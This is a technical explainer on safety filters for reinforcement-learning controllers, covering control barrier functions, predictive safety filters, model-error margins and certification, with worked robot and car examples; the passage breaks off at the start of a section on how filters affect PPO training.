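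$$\dot h = \nabla h \cdot f_0(s) + \nabla h \cdot g(s)\,a$$

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ at every point of the boundary, provided the gradient of $h$ is not zero there. A filter can't use this rule directly because, as Dunlap and colleagues point out, the boundary has no volume, so a controller that samples the state a few times a second will almost never find the system exactly on it. The robot can cross the boundary between one sample and the next.

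Requiring $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere would solve that problem, and some early barrier methods did this. But a robot under that rule could never get closer to a wall than it already is. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern version, which allows $h$ to fall inside the set, but more and more slowly as the boundary approaches:

$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

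The *rate* $\kappa$ is a positive number. The general theory replaces $\kappa h$ with any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero. On the boundary, $h = 0$ and the condition becomes Nagumo's. Inside the set, the condition keeps $h$ at or above $h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, a bound that approaches zero but never reaches it. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the set, $h$ becomes negative, and the condition then forces $h$ to rise, which moves the system back toward the set.

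Inserting the formula for $\dot h$ and moving everything without the action to the right gives

$$b^\top a \ge c, \qquad b^\top = \nabla h \cdot g(s), \quad c = -\kappa h - \nabla h \cdot f_0(s)$$

At each state, $b$ and $c$ are constants, so the inequality is linear in the action. The permitted actions lie on one side of a straight line or plane in the space of actions. The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, at every state in the safe set, at least one available action satisfies the inequality.

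Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall and its policy directly commands its speed $v$ toward the wall. If $h$ is the distance $d$ to the wall, it shrinks at speed $v$, so the condition is $-v \ge -\kappa d$, or $v \le \kappa d$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.6 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. At 1 m from the wall, the limit is 0.5 m/s.

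The rate $\kappa$ determines how early the filter intervenes. With $\kappa = 2$, the limit at 2 m would be 4 m/s, and the filter would not slow a robot moving at 1.6 m/s until it was 0.8 m from the wall. Both settings are safe in continuous time, but a real controller holds each command until its next decision. A robot that holds 4 m/s from a distance of 2 m hits the wall after half a second. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) lists these gaps between decisions among the practical problems that the basic theory leaves open.

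The discrete-time condition compares one decision with the next instead:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1$$

If the robot decides every half second and $\eta = 0.25$, its next distance has to be at least 1.5 m, which again allows 1 m/s. With $\eta = 1$, the next state only has to be in the safe set, which is the test a switching filter uses. Any smaller $\eta$ also blocks some actions that would have kept the system in the set, but it makes the approach to the boundary gentler. The discrete version also has the drawback that it is linear in the action only if $h$ is linear in the state, meaning that the safe set has flat sides.

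### The quadratic program

Finding the closest permitted action is now a small optimization problem:

$$\phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{a'} \|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top a' \ge c$$

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. With a single constraint and no limits on the motors it doesn't even need a solver, because the answer is a formula:

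$$\phi(s,a) = a + \frac{\max(0,\; c - b^\top a)}{b^\top b}\; b$$

If the proposed action satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the formula moves the action the shortest distance to the constraint's boundary. For the robot at 2 m, $b = -1$ and $c = -1$. A proposal of 1.6 violates the constraint by 0.6, so the formula returns 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0.

The benefit over switching to a backup controller is clearer with two motors. Suppose the policy proposes 1.6 m/s toward the wall and 0.8 m/s along it. The filter reduces the first speed to 1.0 m/s and leaves the second unchanged, so the robot keeps moving along the wall. A backup controller that stops the robot would reduce both speeds to zero.

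*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on cruise control and lane keeping. In the docking simulation by Dunlap and colleagues, the filter began correcting the spacecraft as it neared the boundary of the safe set, and the spacecraft never touched the boundary. The filter took 3.25 times as long to run as a switching filter with the same explicit safe set. Dunlap and colleagues recommend projection for physical tests and real operation, and switching where processors are slow or a simulation has to run faster than real time, as it does in most reinforcement learning.

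### When the motor controls acceleration

Few robots can change speed instantly. Suppose the same robot's motor instead sets its acceleration $a$ toward the wall, which is negative when braking. The distance still changes at the rate $-v$, but $v$ is now part of the state, so the condition no longer contains the action. This makes $b$ zero in the formula and leaves the filter nothing to adjust. At 2 m and 1.6 m/s, for example, $-v \ge -0.5d$ is false whatever the motor does at that moment.

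The action appears only in the second derivative of the distance. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints in robotics have this problem, because they limit positions while motors produce forces.

A *higher-order barrier* solves it by treating the first condition as a new function to protect:

$$\psi_0 = d, \qquad \psi_1 = \dot\psi_0 + \kappa_1\psi_0 = -v + 0.5\,d$$

As long as $\psi_1 \ge 0$, the robot obeys the old speed limit. To keep $\psi_1$ non-negative, the filter applies the barrier condition to it, $\dot\psi_1 \ge -\kappa_2\psi_1$. Since $\dot\psi_1 = -a - 0.5v$, this condition does contain the action. With $\kappa_2 = 1$ it works out to

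$$a \le 0.5\,d - 1.5\,v$$

At 2 m and 0.6 m/s, the robot can accelerate by at most 0.1 m/s². At the same distance and 0.8 m/s, it has to brake by at least 0.2 m/s². It also has to start with $\psi_1 \ge 0$, so a robot that starts at 2 m and 1.6 m/s is outside the protected set. The first general versions of the method used constant rates like these. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) extended it to other increasing functions.

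This construction does not account for braking strength. Suppose the robot can brake at 2 m/s², like the car. At the speed limit $v = 0.5d$, the condition requires braking at $0.5v$, which exceeds 2 m/s² once the robot is more than 8 m from the wall. Beyond 16 m, the limit permits speeds from which the robot cannot stop in time. Close to the wall, the limit is far stricter than necessary. At 1 m it permits only 0.5 m/s, although the robot could stop from 2 m/s. Xiao and Belta propose reducing the rates until the conflict with the motor limits disappears. Halving $\kappa_1$ to 0.25 extends the workable range from 8 m to 32 m, but also halves the permitted speed at 1 m.

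The construction fails for some systems. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the action's coefficient in the second derivative is the negative of a state variable. When that variable is zero, the action has no influence, and no choice of rates makes the condition hold.

The better remedy, where someone can work it out, is to build the brakes into the barrier. The explicit formula for the car, $h = d - v^2/4$, is a *braking-distance barrier*. It contains the speed, so its first derivative contains the acceleration, and for a robot moving toward the wall the condition becomes

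$$a \le \frac{2\kappa h}{v} - 2$$

On the boundary, where $h = 0$, the filter has to brake at 2 m/s². The brakes can just deliver this, so the condition can always be satisfied. For the car at 10 m and 6 m/s, $h = 1$. A rate of 0.5 requires braking at 1.83 m/s², and a rate of 2 requires 1.33, close to the minimum of 1.3 for a car that updates its braking every half second.

Ames and colleagues give a general recipe for such barriers, which is to choose a backup controller, such as braking or swerving, and define $h(s)$ as the smallest margin it would allow from $s$ onward. For the car, that gives the formula above. For complicated machines, the computer has to simulate the backup, as with any implicit safe set, and also compute the gradient of $h$, which the filter needs. These calculations become slow as the number of state variables grows. In the comparison by Dunlap and colleagues, a projection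 filter of this kind took 13.3 times as long as the explicit switching filter.

In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) show how a controller can fail when its safety constraint ignores the thrust limits. Their simulated spacecraft has to fly around another one without entering a sphere of 10 m radius, and its thrusters can accelerate it by at most 0.082 m/s² along each axis. A planning controller given only the distance constraint reached a point where no plan could satisfy both that constraint and the thrust limit. The same kind of controller completed the flight when it used a braking-distance barrier. They tested only one starting position, but the failure is what one would expect from the braking car example.

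### When no action satisfies every condition

The filter needs an action that satisfies every constraint and stays within the motor limits. Each added constraint can rule out more actions, and together they may leave none. Suppose the speed-controlled robot is 1 m from the wall, and a cart 0.4 m behind it is moving toward it at 0.8 m/s. With a rate of 0.5 for both constraints, the wall constraint limits the robot to 0.5 m/s. The gap to the cart changes at $v - 0.8$ and may shrink by at most 0.2 m/s, so the robot has to move at 0.6 m/s or more. The robot has not touched anything and could easily satisfy either constraint alone, but no speed satisfies both.

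*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports that, in 100 simulated runs of a ground robot, a competing method had eight safety violations because its quadratic program had no solution.

Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, argue that because the condition has a short horizon, a robot can satisfy it at every step and still reach a state where no action is permitted. This cannot happen with a function that meets the definition, which requires an available action at every state in the set. The problem arises because people often use a function that nobody has checked against the motor limits, such as the plain distance to an obstacle, or combine several barriers that they have checked only separately. Checking is hard for complicated machines, so the criticism is fair in practice, though it doesn't apply to the theory.

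Most filters therefore include *slack variables*. Each condition becomes $b^\top a' + \epsilon \ge c$, where $\epsilon \ge 0$ is the amount by which the action may miss it, and the objective adds a heavy penalty on $\epsilon$. The program then always returns an action. Between the wall and the cart, every speed from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s has the same total slack of 0.1, so the policy's proposal determines which condition is violated. If the policy proposes 1 m/s, the filter executes 0.6 and violates the wall's limit. If the policy proposes standing still, the filter executes 0.5 and violates the cart's. To control which condition is violated, an engineer has to give the two slacks different weights.

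The form of the penalty also matters. With a squared penalty of $100\,\epsilon^2$, the filter for the robot at 2 m would execute about 1.006 m/s instead of 1.0, because a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the penalty and makes the correction smaller. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty proportional to $\epsilon$ and prove that the slack is zero whenever the conditions can be met, provided the weight is large enough. For the robot, any weight above 1.2 is enough.

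What slack gives up is the guarantee for the original set. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, calculate what remains. If the slack never exceeds $\epsilon$, then $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)h(s_t) - \epsilon$. Adding $\epsilon/\eta$ to both sides turns this into the ordinary condition for the function $h + \epsilon/\eta$, so the system stays in the larger set

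$$h(s) \ge -\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}$$

With a slack of at most 5 cm per step and $\eta = 0.25$, the robot may end up 20 cm past the line. An engineer could draw the line 20 cm in front of the wall, but only after showing that the slack stays below 5 cm everywhere in the larger set, including the part past the line. If the robot has weak brakes and is moving too fast, there may be no such bound.

Kushwaha and Biron also relax the condition that the filter enforces after a violation. They require only that $h$ not fall any further, beyond an allowance for model error, whereas the usual condition requires the system to head back toward the safe set. Actions that satisfy the relaxed condition are available much more often, but the filter no longer brings the system back to the safe set.

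### The predictive safety filter

A one-step filter depends on somebody having found a good barrier function. For nonlinear systems, *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) notes, it is hard to find one with a large safe set. The *predictive safety filter* avoids the search by planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compute a sequence of $N$ actions at every time step:

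$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \|a_0 - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \quad s_i \in \mathcal C, \quad s_N \in \mathcal S$$

The plan starts at the current state and respects the motor limits. $\mathcal S$ is a small *terminal set*, such as the neighborhood of a standstill, in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. The objective depends only on the first action, and the rest of the plan shows that a safe continuation exists. The filter executes $a_0$, then plans again from the next state.

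If the new problem has no solution, the filter plans with a shorter horizon, first $N - 1$ steps, then $N - 2$ and so on. With an exact model, these shorter problems always have a solution, because the unused part of the last successful plan still leads to the terminal set. Once the system reaches that set, the known controller takes over.

Model predictive shielding also looks ahead to a small verified set, but it simulates one fixed backup controller. The predictive filter searches over all action sequences, so it accepts every state from which some sequence reaches the set within $N$ steps. If the agent proposes coasting when the car is at 10 m and 6 m/s, a plan of seven half-second steps is long enough, and the filter brakes at about 1.3 m/s², the least that still allows a stop. A short horizon, however, can exclude safe states. The brakes can remove only 4 m/s in four steps, so a filter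 with $N = 4$ would find no plan at 6 m/s even with a kilometer of free road ahead.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The model was learned from data, at first only from around the hanging position, so the limits tightened with each step of a plan and, with their settings, were 38 percent tighter by the end of its 20 steps. The terminal set consisted of slow movements around the hanging position, so the filter let the learner raise the pendulum only while a safe way back down existed. A simple policy search learned the swing-up in eight episodes of 70 steps without a violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same policy broke the limits. The test used one small task and a learner much simpler than PPO, so it shows that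 the filter works but not how well agents learn with it.

Predictive filters and barrier filters differ most in when they intervene. The speed-controlled robot at 2 m can stop at once, so a predictive filter leaves a proposed 1.6 m/s unchanged, while the barrier filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast between filters built directly on an invariant set, which typically act only at its boundary, and barrier filters, which can act earlier. To make the level of caution adjustable without having to invent a barrier, the paper derives one from the invariant set by measuring how far the set could shrink before the state would lie on its edge. This method requires the set to be convex.

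A barrier filter can be more or less cautious than a predictive filter. If its safe set is smaller than necessary, it blocks regions that a predictive filter would allow, but it is not cautious enough if its barrier doesn't account for the motor limits.

Planning takes much more computing time. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) measured an average of 176.5 milliseconds per decision for one predictive filter. A one-step filter that used a neural network trained to imitate the predictive filter's barrier function took 3.0 milliseconds. Over a training run of a million steps, the predictive filter would take 49 hours and the one-step filter 51 minutes. However, the faster filter's safe set depends on how accurately the network learned it.

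Meinert and colleagues found a smaller gap for their spacecraft. Their planning controller took 14.3 milliseconds per decision on average, against 5.8 for a neural network followed by a one-step filter. The slowest decision matters more than the average for a machine that has to act on time, and the planner's slowest took 125.4 milliseconds, longer than the 100 available. The slowest for the network and filter took 17.8 milliseconds. The network and filter also ran on a small microcontroller, in about 28 milliseconds.

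The filter measured at 176.5 milliseconds already combines the two approaches. In its original version, a small disturbance can put the system in a state from which no plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem with slack, which always has a solution. The slack needed measures how far the system is from having a safe plan, and the paper proves that this measure gives a barrier function. Reducing it leads the system back to the states where the original filter works, a result that ordinary slack does not provide.

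### The first designs for reinforcement learning

Two early designs brought the smallest correction into deep reinforcement learning, and later papers still cite both. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a filter for systems such as data center cooling, where operators have logs of past behavior but no equations. They trained a small neural network $w(s)$ to predict how an action changes a safety signal $q$, such as a temperature or a distance, over one time step:

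$$q(s_{t+1}) \approx q(s_t) + w(s_t)^\top a_t$$

The prediction is linear in the action, so the closed-form projection applies. The result, called a *safety layer*, sits on top of the policy network. The layer assumes that at most one constraint needs a correction at a time, which is reasonable for a robot with one nearest obstacle.

The agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and whose policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution. In two tasks, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a target inside a bounded region, in one or three dimensions. In the other two, it fired the thrusters of a spaceship that had to reach a target between walls. The prediction network had ten hidden neurons and learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the safety layer, none of the ten runs on each task violated a constraint. DDPG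 with a penalty near the walls kept violating constraints at every setting tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

The result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because much of the faster learning probably comes from the rule that touching a wall ended the episode. The spaceship earned a reward only at the target, so an unfiltered agent seldom survived long enough to earn one.

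The safety layer also does not account for momentum. It has no decay rate and checks only whether the next state satisfies the constraint, which is the test that fails for the braking car. Its formula predicts no change when the action is zero, so it predicts that a coasting spaceship will stay where it is. Starting corrections at a margin of 5 percent of the corridor's width was enough to protect the spaceship in these simulations. A faster or heavier craft would need a larger margin, and the method does not specify its size.

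Cheng and colleagues started from an approximate model and used the discrete-time barrier condition with slack. A Gaussian process estimated the dynamics that the model missed, and the filter allowed for the uncertainty in that estimate. They also argued that if the policy proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update should improve on the path the car actually took. So they trained a second network to imitate the sum of all earlier corrections and added its output to the policy's proposal before filtering.

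The experiments applied the filter to DDPG and to TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that explicitly limits the size of each policy change. The first task was to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were both 40 percent too high. In the second, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from the cars around it. The filtered agents never left the safe set in either task. Without the filter, the pendulum swung far outside its limits under both algorithms, and almost every car-following run had collisions. The filtered agents also learned faster, although DDPG did not find a good driving policy with or without the filter.

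The pendulum was an easy case for a barrier because the motor could accelerate it by 45 rad/s², while gravity accelerates it by only about 12 rad/s² at the edge of the safe set. Cheng and colleagues assume a valid safe set and acknowledge that computing one is hard. They also report that the filter no longer made any corrections by the end of training on the pendulum. That result is for the policy and the imitation network together, so it doesn't show that the policy had learned to be safe on its own.

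Current designs keep the projection but change much of the rest. Kushwaha and Biron treat the filter as part of the environment when they train SAC and PPO agents, so they don't need the imitation network. Their model is also learned, but it predicts the whole state. When the action does not appear in a barrier condition, as with a drone's altitude, they add a second barrier that combines position and velocity. They also run a check before training that neither early design had. They divide the largest change in the barrier that the motors can cause in one step by the safety margin for model errors, and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. This threshold is only a rough guide, since one task worked at 1.38 and another failed at 0.91.

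Other methods try to work without a filter at run time. During training in *BarrierFormer*, an optimizer calculates the smallest corrections that satisfy the barrier condition over several predicted steps, and a network learns to reproduce them. The trained robot needs no optimization and no model, and in simulated navigation it was safe more often than the methods Chauhan and Garg compared it with. But nothing checks the network's actions at run time, so safety is no longer guaranteed, and the evidence for it is the success rate measured in tests.

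## What a filter guarantees when its model is wrong

A filter checks each action using the next state its model predicts. Suppose the braking car's brakes are wet and deliver only 1.5 m/s², but the filter's model still uses 2 m/s². At 10 m from the wall and 6 m/s, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 9 m and classifies the state as safe. The actual stopping distance is 12 m, so the car hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment.

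A filter's guarantee depends on its model being accurate, but only in the states the machine visits and for the actions it executes there. The learned policy largely determines those states and actions, and it changes throughout training. A filter that works early in training can therefore fail later, when the policy takes the machine into states where the model is inaccurate.

### Three ways to allow for model error

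The oldest remedy is a *worst-case margin*. If the model's error in the state's rate of change never exceeds $r$, a filter can add the most harm such an error could do to the barrier condition:

$$\nabla h \cdot \hat f(s,a) \ge -\kappa h + r\,\|\nabla h\|$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model's prediction of $\dot s$. For the speed-controlled robot 2 m from the wall, with $\kappa = 0.5$, the speed limit drops from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s if the real speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.2 m/s. This is safe as long as the error bound holds for every state and action that can occur. But according to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), the bound is usually unknown, and estimates from data tend to be too low.

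A *statistical margin* needs no such bound. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, records the largest model error in each of several runs of the machine and sorts these errors. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest error becomes the margin. The error in a new run stays within this margin with a probability of at least 95 percent, whatever the distribution of the errors. This assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the policy must be the same.

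The third approach uses experience to train a neural network that either estimates the safety value function or acts as the filter itself. It assumes that the network is accurate near the boundary of the safe set, including in states that were rare in training.

### A margin changes the behavior it was measured on

Statistical margins are circular. The margin determines how the filter acts, the filter's actions determine which states the machine visits, and those states determine the model error that the margin is supposed to cover.

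Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a small example of how badly this can go. Let $x$ be the distance from a wall. The model assumes that a positive action $u$ increases the distance, $\dot x = u$, but the true dynamics are $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, as if the motor were wired backwards. Engineers collect data from runs that start with $x$ between 0 and 1 and use a policy that always outputs $-1$. Every run moves away from the wall and is therefore safe. But the model error is large, and for runs of one time unit the 95 percent margin is about 6.3.

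A filter that uses that margin with $\kappa = 1$ requires $u \ge 6.3 - x$, which is a strong push away from the wall according to the model. In reality, this push drives the machine into the wall from every starting position in less than a fifth of a time unit. The margin was correct for the policy that produced the data. A larger margin would make the crash faster.

They address this by changing the margin in small steps. After each update, they collect new data under the current policy. Before the next update, they bound how far the trajectories could shift and how much the model error could grow as a result. They include that growth in the new margin, so the safety probability carries over from one update to the next. But their analysis only lets the margin change and assumes that the controller proposing actions stays fixed. When the filter is used with PPO, that controller changes too.

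### The Koopman filter

Kushwaha and Biron tested a statistical margin in that harder setting, with SAC and PPO agents learning behind the filter. Their filter learns its model from recorded transitions. A quadrotor does not follow a linear equation in its own state, but it may come close to one if enough extra features are added to the state, an idea named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. The *lifted state* $z$ contains the original coordinates plus radial basis functions, each of which measures how close the state is to some reference point. The planar quadrotor has 64 of these functions and the three-dimensional one 256. A regression then finds matrices $A$ and $B$ such that

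$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t + B a_t$$

The barrier is also linear in the lifted state, $h = c^\top z + d$, so its predicted next value is linear in the action and the filter remains a quadratic program. Solving it takes 52 to 180 microseconds on one processor core.

To set the margin, they hold back a fifth of the recorded episodes and measure the model's error on them. They count only the part that affects the barrier, $|c^\top(z_{t+1} - Az_t - Ba_t)|$, so an error in a drone's sideways speed adds nothing to the margin for its altitude. The margin $\rho$ is the value that 95 percent of these errors stay below, and inside the safe set the filter requires

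$$h(Az_t + Ba_t) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(z_t) + \rho$$

If the real error is at most $\rho$, the true next value of $h$ is at least $(1-\eta)h(z_t)$, which is the ordinary barrier condition. The guarantee therefore requires, at every step, an error within the margin and an action that satisfies the condition without slack.

Coverage of 95 percent per step is weak protection over a whole episode. In 1,000 steps, about 50 errors would exceed the margin. Most would do no harm because the machine is far from its limits, but the proof no longer applies. If an engineer wants a risk of at most 2 percent per episode with two barriers, and adds up the risks of all the steps, each barrier may fail only once in 100,000 steps. Estimating a margin that errors exceed so rarely takes about 100,000 held-out transitions, and the first version of the study used 2,000.

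### Why coverage fell to 3 percent

Even the 95 percent coverage did not hold once the agents had learned. Kushwaha and Biron measured how often the error stayed within the margin while the trained policies ran. The table gives this coverage, in percent, for the median policy and then for the policy with the lowest coverage.

| Task | Little noise in the data | More noise and other fixes |
|---|---|---|
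| Planar quadrotor, hovering | 72 / 3 | 96 / 18 |
| Planar quadrotor, following a path | 54 / 18 | 88 / 39 |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 80 / 10 | 96 / 85 |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 31 / 15 | 93 / 78 |
| Walker, a two-legged robot | 23 / 7 | 64 / 29 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 18 / 0 | 53 / 2 |

The main cause was *weak excitation*, meaning that the actions in the data varied too little independently of the state. Suppose a car's speed changes by half the commanded acceleration at each half-second step, $v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.5a_t$, and the data come from a controller that always chooses $a = -0.4v$. Every recorded step satisfies $v_{t+1} = 0.8v_t$, so a regression can fit the data perfectly with a model in which the action has no effect. The error on held-out data is zero, so the margin is zero too. If a learned policy accelerates at 2 m/s² from 5 m/s, this model predicts 4 m/s,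 but the car reaches 6 m/s.

Random noise in the actions breaks the correlation between state and action, so the regression can separate their effects. When Kushwaha and Biron raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.02–0.05 to 0.3, median coverage on the quadrotors rose to 88–96 percent. Two further data collections gave similar medians of 92–99 percent.

Noise may not account for all of the improvement, because two other things changed at the same time. One change removed artificial jumps in the angles, such as the one from 180 to −180 degrees. The other kept whole episodes together when holding data back, since neighboring steps of an episode are nearly identical and splitting them between fitting and testing makes a model look better than it is. The repair worked for typical policies but not for all of them. One policy on the planar quadrotor still had only 18 percent coverage.

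The quadrotor tests also provide little evidence of how well the margin protects, because the agents seldom came close enough to a limit for the margin to matter. With SAC, they came that close on at most 2.8 percent of steps. On the 3D quadrotor, the filter changed SAC's action on no more than 0.1 percent of steps, and SAC with a small penalty in the reward instead of a filter also flew every test episode without breaking a protected limit. The filter had to intervene more with PPO, whose agents broke a protected limit in 6 percent of episodes on both 3D tasks even with the filter on.

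### Can the motors deliver the margin?

A margin also uses some of the motors' capacity. Suppose the speed-controlled robot can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction and chooses a new speed every half second, so it can change its distance to the wall by up to 1 m per step. A robot at the wall has to back away at 0.2 m/s with a margin of 0.1 m, and at 1.6 m/s with a margin of 0.8 m. A margin of 1.2 m would require 2.4 m/s, which is faster than the robot can move, so the filter has to use slack.

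As a check before training, Kushwaha and Biron divide that one-step change by the margin to get the *actuation-authority ratio*, which is 10, 1.25 and 0.83 in the three cases. If the ratio is below 1, no action can meet the condition at the boundary. Their warning threshold is 2, which leaves the actuators some strength for the correction itself. The ratio also reveals a badly chosen barrier. For example, it is near zero for a barrier on a drone's height alone, because thrust hardly changes the height within one step.

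The ratio does not detect a margin that is too small. In the example of the car with the useless action, if the margin were zero and the model gave the action any effect, the ratio would be infinite no matter how weak the motor was.

### Certification with fresh episodes

Since the per-step guarantee fails when the policy changes, Kushwaha and Biron certify the policy and filter together after training. They freeze both, run them on new episodes, and use the violations to bound the risk of a violation in another episode. These episodes come from the policy that will be deployed, so there is no policy change to correct for. The bound holds even if the model is wrong.

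If the true risk of a violation were 1 percent per episode, 300 episodes in a row without one would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So after 300 episodes without a violation, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 percent per episode.

This guarantee is weaker than the one barrier functions offer with an exact model. It permits some failures, does not cover training, and applies only to the conditions of the test. Kushwaha and Biron found that the method failed when a quadrotor was just 5 percent heavier than normal. On some tasks, the method led to fewer violations during training than a reward penalty did, but it did not eliminate them. On the planar path-following task, it had 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for the penalty.

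### Where the method failed

When the filter used the margin from the calibration data, it did not keep the walking and running robots within their speed limit. Walker broke the limit on 31.9 percent of time steps and HalfCheetah on 72.3 percent, probably because each footfall changes the speed abruptly, which a linear model with smooth features captures badly.

Adjusting the margin during training and then freezing it reduced violations to 2.4 percent on Walker and zero on HalfCheetah, but it also lowered the return from 3,095 to 2,540 on Walker and from 3,219 to 2,710 on HalfCheetah. A small reward penalty without a filter did better on both robots, with returns of 2,882 and 2,952 and no violations. A margin large enough for certification eliminated most of the return. The method also failed on Point Run 0, a navigation task.

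All these results come from the current version of the study. Kushwaha and Biron audited their first two versions, repeated the whole study and listed the claims that did not survive:

- *Zero violations on the cart-pole.* A corrected evaluation found that the earlier PPO agent broke its limits on about 14 percent of steps. The new agents do have no protected violations there, though SAC needs a penalty for interventions to train reliably, because learning behind a projection filter can stall.
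- *A 96.8 percent reduction in violations on quadrotor path-following.* The benchmark had silently started some episodes outside the angle limit, and the path itself required breaking the speed limit on 41 percent of its steps. In the corrected 3D task, SAC breaks no limit that has a barrier, but it breaks limits without one on 12.6 percent of steps.
- *The margin predicts how well the filter works.* With the margin held fixed, coverage ranged from 0.3 to 95 percent depending on the policy.
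- *Formal safety at every step, at no cost in performance.* The proof is conditional, and the certified margins on the walking and running robots are expensive.
- *Statistical safety theorems.* They assumed that the calibration data and the trained policy's data came from the same distribution.

The last flaw was visible from the start. The first version remarked that learning generally violates this assumption, but it still presented the theorem.

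### Filters learned by neural networks

A filter can keep the agent away from places where the model predicts poorly, instead of adding a margin for poor predictions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, Dyna-SAuR. Seven neural networks learn the dynamics from the same data. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the size of the differences measures the model's uncertainty. Another network learns the filter entirely inside this model, and its training counts both crashes and entering an uncertain region as failures. As the agent collects data, the region where the model is certain grows and the filter permits more.

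The filter network outputs a half-space of permitted actions, $w^\top a \ge b$, as a barrier filter does. It earns 1 point for every step that is safe and certain. A failure ends the run and, at a discount factor of 0.99, costs 100 points. Eisele and colleagues prove that a state's value $Q$ under this reward bounds the expected time to failure:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_\gamma \frac{1 - Q(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

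A value of 90, for instance, implies at least 298 steps on average. But this bound applies to the exact value, and the filter has only a network's estimate of the value under the learned model, not on the real machine. The only other proof is that the network's outputs correspond one to one with the possible half-spaces, which makes learning easier but not safer.

The evidence for Dyna-SAuR's safety is experimental. It was tested on a cart-pole that had to reach a target near the end of its track, and on Walker with limits on height and tilt. In both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and no cart-pole run had more than one failure. The paper also reports a check of the learned models against the simulator on two slices of the cart-pole's state space, where every prediction in the region classed as certain had an error below 0.01. It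 reports no such check for Walker.

Those failure counts leave out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. This took 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for Walker, a hundred times as many as each later round of training adds. On a physical robot, much of the danger could come from that first phase, unless safe recordings already exist.

In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) use PPO to train the filter itself. The filter has the same form of quadratic program as a predictive filter, but PPO learns the numbers in its constraints from rewards for staying safe and making only small changes to actions. The filter then computes the action in a fixed number of solver steps, such as ten. On the cart-pole, this takes about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations than the conventional predictive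 filter.

Because the filter is still a quadratic program, a second optimization can search all safe states and all proposed actions for the worst next state. If that state is safe, a system that starts in a safe state will always stay in safe states. But this check requires the matrices of a linear model, so only the training is model-free. It also assumes that the solver runs until it converges. The theorem does not cover the simulated cart-pole, because the cart-pole is nonlinear.

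Yin and colleagues report no violations by the trained filters in simulation at any noise level on three systems, with 100 episodes per setting. By the same arithmetic as before, 100 episodes without a violation support a claim that the risk is below about 3 percent per episode. The conventional filter ran out of feasible plans at the highest noise levels, even on a simple linear system. A predictive filter with an exact model, a valid terminal set and a recoverable start always has a feasible plan, so the comparison probably understates what a well-built one can do.

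## How a filter changes what PPO learns from

Even a filter with an exact model complicates learning, because the action that earned a reward is often not the action the policy proposed. Most agents in continuous control already face a mild form of this problem. A Gaussian policy sometimes proposes a torque larger than the motor can deliver, and the software clips it to the motor's limit. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) justifies this by treating the clipping as part of the environment, so the agent may propose any torque, and every torque beyond the limit has the same effect. The same argument works for a safety filter, but a filter's limits change with the state and can exclude most of the actions the policy proposes.

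### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Suppose that in some state the pendulum's policy proposes torques with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that a projection filter reduces every torque above 0.3 to 0.3.

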